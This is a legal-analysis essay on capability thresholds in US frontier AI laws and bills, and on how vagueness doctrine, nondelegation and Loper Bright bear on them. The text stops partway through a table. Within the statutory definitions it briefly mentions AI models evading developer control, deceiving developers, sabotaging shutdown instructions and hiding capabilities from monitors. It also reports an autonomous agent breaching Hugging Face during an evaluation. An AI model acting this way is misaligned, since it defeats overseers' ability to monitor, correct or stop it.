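# Vagueness, Nondelegation and the End of Chevron Deference as Limits on AI Capability Thresholds

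## What US AI laws say about dangerous capabilities, and which legal limits apply

A capability threshold is a line in a law that depends on what an artificial intelligence model can do. For example, a legislature might require a report from the developer of any model that can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The common alternative is a compute threshold, which depends on how many arithmetic operations the developer used to train the model. American texts repeatedly use the figure 10^26. A developer can calculate the number of operations in advance, but there is no similar way to count a model's ability to help with a weapon, so lawmakers mostly describe such abilities with ordinary words like "materially", "serious" and "expert-level".

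As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute on the safety of the most advanced models. The US texts that address dangerous capabilities are an executive order that lasted less than fifteen months, a handful of state laws and several bills in the House of Representatives. Three legal limits are relevant to them. Courts can refuse to enforce a law that is too vague to follow. Congress cannot give away its power to make law. And since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer accept a federal agency's reading of an unclear statute merely because it is reasonable. How much each limit matters depends on who wrote the text and where in it the capability wording appears.

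### Coverage, trigger and duty

US AI laws use capability wording in three places. Coverage clauses use it to define which models and companies the law applies to. Triggers use it to define the event that starts an obligation, such as discovering that a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Duties use it to describe what the developer must do or achieve, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level.

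A company that misjudges a coverage clause may break every other provision without knowing that any of them applied. If it misjudges a trigger, it usually misses a deadline. Even a company that knows the law covers it and that a deadline applies may not know how much safety work is enough to meet the duty.

Defining a law's coverage by capability also creates a timing problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024) points out that the capabilities of the most advanced models are hard to predict before development and sometimes remain unknown afterward, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It also acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms keep producing capable models with less compute.

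A drafter who still wants a capability threshold can set specific, objective criteria, such as a score on a particular test, or describe the ability in general terms and let whoever later applies the law decide whether a model has it. None of the texts quoted below specifies a test.

### Two definitions no longer in play

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined the models it covered partly by their capabilities. A "dual-use foundation model" had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to national economic security or to public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such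 tasks: "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

In practice these words had very little effect. The order directed the Department of Commerce to define technical conditions for its reporting duty. Until then, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that the 10^26 threshold was the only test for a general-purpose model. Commerce never finished its rule, President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and no court ever had to decide what "substantially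 lowering the barrier" means.

California's SB 1047 came closer to making a company judge capability for itself. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model with enough training compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a 10^26 model of 2024, as measured on benchmarks commonly used for the leading models. The clause named no benchmark and set no score. Few if any models of that size existed in 2024, so a developer in 2028 would have had to estimate how a largely hypothetical model would have performed on benchmarks the developer chose. The State Assembly replaced the clause with a cost test of $100 million, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

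### The state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law uses numerical thresholds to determine which models and companies it covers. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company with such a model and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

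The capability wording sits further in, in the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 uses that label for a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
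- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most of the statute's obligations refer back to this definition. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state sets no threshold itself, so each company defines its own, in its own words or with its own tests, and the Attorney General can then hold the company to what it published. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company can check SB 53's coverage clause with arithmetic, but the law's duties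 and reporting triggers both contain loosely worded judgments about capability.

New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in early 2026. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, require developers to publish a framework with thresholds they set themselves, and define catastrophic risk in similar terms. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

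In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a third state frontier AI law. That June, two members of Congress drafted a federal framework, the Great American AI Act. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the leading state laws that the framework would turn into federal law. The draft would also have barred state rules for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes. It never became law, but a narrower bill grew out of it.

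### The FRONTIER Act

That bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is the most detailed of the federal texts.

The bill's coverage again depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations. The sponsors' posted copy prints the figure as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, and its cross-references point to lettered subsections of a definitions section that has only numbered paragraphs. No court would hold Congress to a threshold of 260, but the figure still needs to be printed correctly because coverage depends on it.

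The bill sets two further tiers for developers above the compute threshold, based on revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register, publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The framework must cover the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to judge dangerous capability, so developers set their own thresholds, as in California.

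The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. But where SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available", and it adds cyber weapons to the list. The new wording replaces a question of degree with something closer to a question of fact, which someone could try to settle by searching. However, it also covers trivial help that happens to be unpublished, which only the other elements (a material contribution, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) exclude.

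A further standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", applies to very large developers. Mitigation is acceptable when it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. This is the loosest wording in any of the texts. Applying it requires forecasting all the good a general-purpose model will do, forecasting an event that has never happened, and measuring both on a common scale.

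Private assessors apply the standard first. Very large developers must hire a licensed outside assessor, called an independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards reach the acceptable level. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, licenses assessors based on the benchmarks and methods they propose. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's license if models it verified fall short, unless the assessor had flagged the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

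The bill has no clause ordering a developer to reach the acceptable level. A developer faces penalties for failing to hire an assessor, give it access, answer its reports or publish them. The developer must also describe how it will respond to a recommended correction, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that response is enough. The Under Secretary could close this gap, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Until that happens, the vaguest phrase in the bill binds assessors more directly than developers.

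The Under Secretary can also change who falls under the law by issuing regulations that "increase" the compute and money thresholds. The new thresholds must be set at whatever level best separates the models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not. The official must take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill gives no power to lower it. The sponsors may have meant this as restraint. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the whole rulemaking power as "narrow".

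Finally, the Secretary of Commerce has an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or even internal use of a frontier model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A well-supported judgment about what the model can do, and how soon, could be enough, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred the same day to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. The text may soon change, because on November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with full text to follow, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. The summary instead describes a federal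 floor that keeps more protective state laws and displaces weaker ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. The full text of the update had not been published by the end of November, so the July wording is still the only statutory wording.

### The reporting bill and the shutdown bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has the purest capability threshold of any of these texts. It directs the Secretary of Commerce to issue regulations within 180 days that "establish capability or other thresholds" for deciding which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill itself sets no numerical cutoff for coverage. Its only other guidance on setting the thresholds is that the Secretary must give "particular weight" to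 whether a model is capable of, or presents a significant risk of, the activities that developers must report.

Several of those activities are capabilities. A developer must report abilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure. It must also report abilities that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons by giving "uplift" to people who would otherwise lack the means. In both cases, the ability must reach "a scale, speed, or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks". The developer must also report evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, and the Secretary can add any other capability by rule.

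The deadline is seven days after the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity "has occurred". That works for a theft of model weights but is awkward for a capability, which does not occur on a particular date. If a model's score on a hacking test rises gradually over six months of training, the bill gives no way to tell when the seven days begin. The drafters seem to have anticipated problems, since they direct the Secretary to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity" in the regulations and to describe clearly what developers must report. They also bar the government from using a report to regulate the company that filed it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Moran introduced the bill in late June 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), and it has not become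 law.

A month later Moran joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in introducing the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred", so a dangerous capability alone would not be enough. The release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), instead describes a power for the Department of Homeland Security to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which would be a capability threshold. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act fits that description better than H.R. 9917 does.

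The list of covered incidents is also broad. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, but also three kinds of incident that require no harm: sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of a capability from a monitoring mechanism, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. On a literal reading, an AI sales agent that pursued the wrong target would qualify, and only the requirement that an order be proportionate would protect its operator from a shutdown.

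Coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act requires training compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. These figures can change because the Secretary must update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering "the capabilities of covered technology" among other things, including any other factor the Secretary finds relevant.

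The bill also exempts structured testing, so it may not cover incidents like the one that drew attention to it. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began in an internal evaluation and used an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. At the end of November 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends.

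### The three limits

*Vagueness.* The Constitution bars government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long read this to mean that a law is void for vagueness if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it as they please. A company can challenge the law as a whole (a facial challenge) or its use against particular conduct (an as-applied challenge). Courts tolerate more imprecision in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, and more when a law punishes only people who knew what they were doing (a scienter requirement).

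The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing that power to others. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a statute if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court last struck down a federal statute for lacking such a principle in 1935, so this limit has long been weak, though several current justices would like to strengthen it. Courts are warier when the power goes to a private body, so the licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act raise a question about private delegation that the Under Secretary's rules do not.

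For forty years, under a doctrine named after the 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* ended that. Judges now interpret such statutes themselves and give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserves. This limit cannot void a statute, but it means a court, rather than the Secretary, ultimately decides what a phrase like "imminent catastrophic risk" means. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term or set a value, and the clause on "capability or other thresholds" in the AI Incident Reporting Act looks like an attempt to do that. Under the related major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims powers of great economic or political significance.

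The limits differ in reach because they come from different sources.

| Limit | Federal statutes | Federal agency rules | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void for vagueness | Yes (Fifth Amendment) | Yes (Fifth Amendment) | Yes (Fourteenth Amendment) |
| Nondelegation | Yes, where the statute hands over power | Indirectly: a rule falls with the statute behind it | No |
| Courts' own reading since *Loper Bright* | Governs how courts interpret the statute, but cannot void it | Yes: a rule that rests on a misreading falls | No |

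The right-hand column matters most today because the only frontier AI laws enacted so far are state laws. Of the three federal limits, only vagueness applies to them, although state constitutions and state courts have their own rules on delegation and deference. All three limits would apply to the federal bills if enacted.

Agency rules are the most open to legal challenge. A rule can be challenged as too vague, as resting on an invalid grant of power, or as misreading the statute. A challenger can also argue that the agency skipped a procedural step or reasoned badly, which nobody can argue against an act of Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes this as a trade-off. Agencies can write detailed definitions and update them quickly, while a definition in a statute is slow to change but harder to overturn in court.

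### Penalties, and who can sue before enforcement

Penalties bear on the vagueness question, since courts expect more clarity as the consequences grow. The maximum civil penalties run as follows.

| Text | Maximum civil penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General |
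| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for breaching an emergency order | US Attorney General; for most duties also state attorneys general who opt in |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million per day | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $2 million per day; $20 million per day for defying a shutdown order | Secretary of Homeland Security |

Only the FRONTIER Act adds prison time, up to ten years for willfully violating an emergency order. The order's required contents ease the vagueness concern, because it must describe the restrictions and, "with reasonable particularity", the conduct behind the risk. No one could go to prison unless the developer had received a specific order and chosen to ignore it.

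A company can challenge a law in federal court before being penalized. *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) allows this if the company intends to do something the law arguably forbids, the Constitution arguably protects that conduct, and there is a credible threat of enforcement. Courts accept such early suits most readily when speech is at stake, so a developer that objects to a compelled public report can sue early more easily than one that objects only to unclear wording. A trade association can sue for its members. The usual defendant in a challenge to a state law is the official who enforces it, here the attorney general. A regulated company can normally challenge a federal rule once it is final. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction generally protects only the parties who brought the case, so one developer's victory over a statute would not by itself protect its competitors.

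When developers set their own thresholds, it is harder for them to bring a vagueness challenge before the law is enforced. A company can hardly claim not to understand a threshold it wrote. It would have to challenge the surrounding statutory terms, such as "catastrophic risk", and explain why they put it in legal danger now.

The two bills with shutdown powers set different rules for court review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company may ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and may petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary begins with a provisional order, which can last about 45 days. No court may review it until a final order follows, except on a claim that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution.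 A developer could therefore bring a vagueness or nondelegation challenge at once, but would have to wait for the final order to argue that the Secretary had misread "imminent catastrophic risk". It could not save that argument for the enforcement case, because the bill bars challenges to a final order's validity there.

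## When capability wording is too vague to enforce

Courts rarely strike down a statute as too vague, and they often see words like "materially" and "serious." But between 2015 and 2019 the Supreme Court struck down three federal provisions because they required judges to rate the danger of an imagined event. A law based on what someone could do with an AI model can seem to require the same kind of judgment.

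### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Courts usually take the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined about 200 people demonstrating next to an Illinois high school over its treatment of Black students. A jury convicted him under an ordinance that banned deliberate noise or distraction next to a school in session if it "disturbs or tends to disturb" the school's good order, and he was fined $25. He argued that the ordinance was too vague to enforce against anyone.

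The Court gave three reasons why vague laws are a problem. They deny people a reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited. They leave police, judges and juries without standards, so enforcement becomes policymaking case by case. And when a vague law touches on speech, people who can't tell what it prohibits also avoid speech that it allows.

The Court still upheld the ordinance, though it called the question close. "We can never expect mathematical certainty from our language," Justice Marshall wrote. The ordinance needed no decibel limit because it covered only willful acts and because a court could measure the disturbance against an external standard, the normal running of a school. Marshall contrasted it with a Cincinnati ordinance that punished groups on the sidewalk for behaving in a manner "annoying" to passersby. The Court had struck down that ordinance a year earlier because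 guilt depended on a stranger's feelings.

"Expert-level assistance", the phrase in California's SB 53, is closer to the school ordinance because a court can hear from experts. But a graduate student in microbiology and a retired weapons scientist are both experts, and SB 53 does not specify which one sets the standard. A court has less to go on in interpreting "serious" and "materially", apart from the deaths and damage that the statutes list after them.

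The need for enforcement standards may matter more than notice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has called it the "more important aspect" of the doctrine. A law can therefore be open to a vagueness challenge if it gives officials no guidance on whom to pursue, even if a company's lawyers can guess roughly what it means.

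### How much clarity a law needs

The U.S. Supreme Court listed the factors that make the test stricter or looser in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The Illinois village required a $150 license to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside sold records, jewelry and smoking accessories, including roach clips, which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. It sued without waiting to be prosecuted.

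The Court applies a less strict vagueness test to economic regulation, because it expects businesses to read the relevant law before they act, and they can often settle a doubt by asking the regulator. Flipside could have petitioned the village for an interpretive rule but went to court instead. The Court is also more tolerant when the penalty is civil, because the consequences of a wrong guess are less severe, and when the law has a scienter requirement. It requires more clarity when a law threatens constitutional rights such as free speech, a factor it called "perhaps the most important".

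A penalty can be severe even if the law calls it civil. In *Hoffman Estates*, the village could fine a shop at most $500 for each day of violation. But it conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", and few shops would want to register as sellers of drug equipment, so the Court was prepared to apply the stricter vagueness test used for criminal laws, which the ordinance passed. The penalties in the AI texts are also civil, and they range from $1 million per violation to $20 million per day. A developer would cite *Hoffman Estates* to argue for the stricter test.

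A scienter requirement does not always solve the notice problem. A statute that punishes only developers who knew their model's test results does not protect a developer who knew the results but had no idea that they counted as "expert-level". The problem goes away when the government must also prove that the developer knew or should have known its conduct was unlawful. One court that the Congressional Research Service quotes thought it logically impossible for such a defendant to lack notice.

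Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the *Hoffman Estates* factors "blunt categorizations", and AI laws illustrate the problem. A duty to publish a report about dangerous capabilities regulates a business, which loosens the vagueness test, but it also compels the company to speak, which tightens the test. The Court gave speech the most weight but didn't otherwise explain how to combine the two factors.

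The ordinance is also a useful comparison because it regulated objects by their function. The Court read "designed for use" to refer to an item's "objective features", regardless of what the shop or the customer intended. That reading clearly covered roach clips and clearly excluded ordinary pipes, which people mostly use for tobacco. A developer can use this reasoning to argue that a court should look at the model itself and ignore what any particular customer intends. But the treatment of ordinary pipes doesn't carry over to general-purpose models. Nearly everyone uses such a model for something harmless too, yet a capability threshold deliberately covers it because of what else it could do. If a court narrowed the law to the model's principal use, the law would have nothing left to cover.

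### Why a whole law rarely falls

Flipside brought a facial challenge, which the Court said succeeds, when no constitutionally protected conduct is at stake, only if the law is "impermissibly vague in all of its applications". A company that the law clearly covers cannot win by showing that the law is unclear for others. Flipside sold roach clips, displayed books such as *The Pleasures of Cocaine* near its pipes, and posted a sign saying that buyers of "head supplies" had to be 18. Those facts were enough for it to lose, even though village officials had disagreed in their testimony about which items the ordinance covered.

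A frontier developer who challenged "expert-level" as vague would face the same difficulty. If a model guided a complete novice through making and releasing a pathogen, nobody would dispute that its help was "expert-level". Under the *Hoffman Estates* rule, that one clear case is enough to defeat a facial challenge.

The rule has been less secure since the 2015 case of Samuel Johnson, discussed below, in which the majority wrote that a vague provision does not become constitutional merely because some conduct obviously violates it. The Court had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would clearly be unjust. The Congressional Research Service describes the law since Johnson as "not entirely clear". Courts still default to as-applied challenges but are more open to facial ones when speech is involved. One federal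 district court has suggested that a facial challenge may also be possible where a law carries a "high risk" of arbitrary enforcement.

For most developers, the realistic option is an as-applied challenge, which requires facts about a particular model, its test results and the decision not to report. The developer would probably have to show a judge its own evaluations and argue that they left the question open.

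Before striking down a law, a federal court must also consider reading it more narrowly. It can narrow an act of Congress itself, but not a state law. In *Grayned*, the Supreme Court noted this limit and looked instead for narrower readings that the Illinois courts had already adopted for similar wording. Under *Hoffman Estates*, a federal court must also consider a limiting interpretation from the state's enforcement agency. A careful statement from the state's attorney general could therefore do a good deal to protect SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

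### Three provisions that failed

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon, which generally carried up to ten years in prison. The Act raised that to at least fifteen for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony." It defined the term to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else. Lawyers call a catch-all like the last item a residual clause. One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barreled shotgun, and the question was whether that crime counted as a violent felony.

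The question was difficult because the categorical approach required a judge to picture "the ordinary case" of the crime and decide how risky that was, rather than consider what Johnson had done with the shotgun. The justices could not agree even on attempted burglary. In an earlier decision, the majority pictured a homeowner giving chase and a violent struggle, while Justice Scalia, dissenting, pictured someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running off. Nothing in the statute made one picture more correct than the other.

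Scalia now wrote for the majority, and found two uncertainties in the clause. Judges had no reliable way to identify the ordinary case and estimate its risk, and no way to tell how much risk the clause required. He accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but held that together they produced more unpredictability than due process allows. Part of his evidence was that the Court had interpreted the clause four times since 2007, using a different test nearly every time, and that lower courts disagreed even about what kind of question they were supposed to answer.

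The government warned that dozens of other laws using phrases like "substantial risk" would also be in doubt. The Court replied that it did not generally doubt those laws, because almost all of them require judging the risk of what a particular person did on a particular occasion. It quoted a 1913 antitrust decision, which said that in law "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some question of degree in many cases. The clause failed because courts had to apply the words "serious potential risk" to what Scalia called a "judge-imagined abstraction" rather than to actual conduct.

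The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the *Johnson* ruling beyond criminal sentencing. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, had two California burglary convictions. The government sought to deport him, arguing that burglary was a "crime of violence", defined to include any felony that "by its nature" involves a substantial risk of physical force. Five justices found that this definition, like the one in *Johnson*, required courts to imagine an ordinary case of the crime and left unclear how much risk was enough.

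A year later, the Court considered nearly identical words in a law on gun crimes. This time the government asked for what the Court called a "case specific method", based on what the defendant had actually done, which was a change from its earlier position (publicdefenders.us, *United States v. Davis*). The Court answered that Congress might have been wise to write the law that way but had not, and it held the clause void (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States v. Davis*, 2019). Justice Gorsuch wrote for the five justices in the majority and Justice Kavanaugh for the four in dissent (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Davis*, 2019).

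Under these cases, a legislature may use a loose standard of risk if it directs courts to apply it to real facts. But the *Davis* majority that enforced this rule was narrow, and as of June 2026 only three of its five members were still on the Court, along with all four dissenters. Justices Barrett and Jackson, who joined later, could decide the next case.

### Civil penalties and Justice Gorsuch

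Every AI penalty described earlier is civil, apart from the prison term in the FRONTIER Act. In *Dimaya*, the government argued that civil laws should face a much weaker vagueness test. Four justices rejected that argument, but only for deportation cases, because deportation is so grave.

Justice Gorsuch cast the fifth vote and went much further. In his view, a civil law that takes away life, liberty or property should generally give the same fair notice as a criminal one. He noted that English and early American courts refused to apply unclear laws in civil cases too, and that many civil penalties are now harsher than the punishment for a minor crime. Civil penalties now include fines that are "confiscatory rather than compensatory" and the loss of a home or professional license. He saw no reason why Congress should have to speak more clearly to deport someone than to take away the license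 a family lives on.

This would help an AI developer considerably, since a fine of $2 million a day or an order to withdraw a product resembles the penalties on that list. But Gorsuch wrote only for himself, and *Hoffman Estates* remains the rule. Justice Thomas, by contrast, has questioned whether the Constitution, as originally understood, supports the vagueness doctrine at all.

The Court had a chance to say more about vagueness in *United States v. Hemani* (2026), but Gorsuch's opinion for the Court rests entirely on the Second Amendment. Ali Hemani, who used marijuana about every other day, faced up to fifteen years in prison under a law that bars any "unlawful user" of drugs from having a gun. The law does not specify how much use makes someone a user. Hemani's lawyers put vagueness first in their brief, and at oral argument Gorsuch complained that the government "has not been able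 to define what a user is". As of the end of that term in the summer of 2026, the Court had not struck down another federal statute as vague since *Davis*.

Joel Johnson, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Hemani, believes the real problem was vagueness. In Pepperdine Caruso School of Law's *A Victory for the Defendant in United States v. Hemani*, he describes the milder remedy the brief proposed, which was to confine the law to its clear core, people who are impaired while armed. If a federal capability threshold ever came before the Court, it seems likelier that the Court would narrow it this way than void it. Drug use and model ability both run along a scale with no obvious cutoff, and a judge reluctant to void a safety law can hold that it covers only the top of the scale.

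### Is a capability an imagined case?

A developer's best argument would try to bring capability thresholds under *Johnson*. It runs like this:

1. A model has no single level of ability. Its performance depends on how the user words the request, whether it can search the web or run code, how many attempts it gets, how much the user already knows and whether the safeguards are on.
2. The statutes mostly leave those conditions open. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" without mentioning a user, a set of tools or a test.
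3. A court must therefore picture a typical user with a typical setup, and then picture what that user would manage to do. This is the "ordinary case" again.
4. The court must then decide whether the help it has pictured is "expert-level" or the contribution "material", and neither word marks a definite level.

If this is right, capability wording combines the same two uncertainties that made the residual clause unconstitutionally vague. A developer could also cite Gorsuch's concurrence in *Dimaya*, where he asks whether a judge must "predict the effects of new technology on what qualifies as the ordinary case".

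The government's natural answer to the claim about varying ability is that a model is a real object that anyone with access can test, unlike the ordinary attempted burglary. Once the tester has fixed the prompt, the tools and the safeguards, the test yields a score. The ability is still real even though the score changes with those conditions. A truck's stopping distance also changes with its load and the state of the road, and regulators still write braking rules. But a braking rule can state the load and the road surface, while the AI statutes leave out the equivalent test conditions. The government's answer is therefore a good one, but it makes the missing conditions the main issue.

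On those points, the government can say that developers know their models better than anyone, since they choose which tools to ship and run the tests. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court rejected the complaint that the village had never explained what a roach clip was, because everyone in the trade knew. A court could also fill the gap with a sensible default by judging the model as the developer released it, together with any changes that users could foreseeably make. SB 53 supports this default because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only a "foreseeable and material" risk.

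This answer is weaker than it looks, because a developer may understand all forty of its test results and still not know which ones matter under the law. However, a legislature can fix much of the problem with one clause. President Biden's executive order settled whether safeguards matter by covering models even if they had them. The AI Incident Reporting Act partly settles which users matter by referring to uplift to people who would otherwise lack the means.

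The argument depends most on the claim that a court has to imagine a user, but this is also where the comparison with *Johnson* is most strained. Judges routinely imagine people, as when they decide in negligence cases what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The residual clause was peculiar because judges had to ignore the facts in front of them, so it made no difference whether Johnson's shotgun had been locked in a cabinet or pointed at someone. In a case against a developer, the judge could consider all the facts, including which tests the company ran, what its own staff concluded, what warnings it received and how real customers used the model. The court would be judging what a company actually did, and the *Johnson* majority said that was generally fine.

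This works best when the enforcement case concerns something the developer did, and less well when the law defines a risk and not just an ability. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, combines an ability to give expert-level help and a foreseeable risk of mass harm. A developer can test the ability, but assessing the risk requires someone to imagine the user obtaining materials, avoiding the police and succeeding. *Johnson* criticized that step specifically, because a judge had to guess how the imagined crime would play out afterward. It also relied on *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), which rejected a law that depended on what farm machinery would have cost in a hypothetical normal market. The defendant in that case was a manufacturer, so the objection to imaginary conditions is not confined to criminal sentencing.

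The complaint about words like "material" and "expert-level" is weak on its own. Statutes often use "reasonable" and "material", and the Court said in *Johnson* that it did not generally object to matters of degree. These words raise a constitutional problem only if the use of an imagined user raises one too.

A developer bringing the first such case would also have no history of failed interpretation to cite. Scalia could point to nine years of failed attempts to make sense of the residual clause, and the Court had twice rejected vagueness objections to that clause before it accepted one. Overall, the vagueness argument seems unlikely to invalidate a capability threshold on its face. It has a better chance if the developer's model is close to the threshold and neither the law nor any regulation specifies testing conditions.

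### A model that scores 38% or 71%

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests its model on troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The model answers 38% of the questions correctly under plain prompting and 71% when it can search the scientific literature and run code. The statute in this example covers any model that gives "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, but it doesn't specify a test or the conditions for testing.

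The gap between the model's two scores matters only if human specialists' average on the same test falls between them, at 55% for instance. If specialists average 30%, the model outscores them under either set of conditions, so the law covers the developer on any sensible reading, and the developer cannot object that the law is unclear for others. If specialists average 85%, the model falls short under both. A test score is also only indirect evidence of "assistance", since answering questions well is not the same as helping a novice complete the work.

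What the developer released also matters. If the product came with search and code tools built in, 71% is the figure for the real product, since nobody uses the version that 38% describes. The case is harder if the developer released the bare model, knowing that customers could connect such tools themselves. The table applies the *Hoffman Estates* factors to that harder case, for three legal consequences.

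| Factor | Duty to disclose | Civil fine of $1 million | Shutdown order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business regulation | Yes, so a looser test | Yes, so a looser test | Yes, so a looser test |
| Severity | Low: the cost of a report and some stigma | Civil in name, but large enough to punish | Civil in name, but removes a product from the market |
| Scienter | Helps if the duty covers only what the developer knows or reasonably believes | Helps only if the state must prove the developer knew it was covered | Present when a company defies the order, absent from the finding behind it |
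| Chance to ask first | Good, if an agency answers questions | Good before release, useless afterward | Poor in an emergency |
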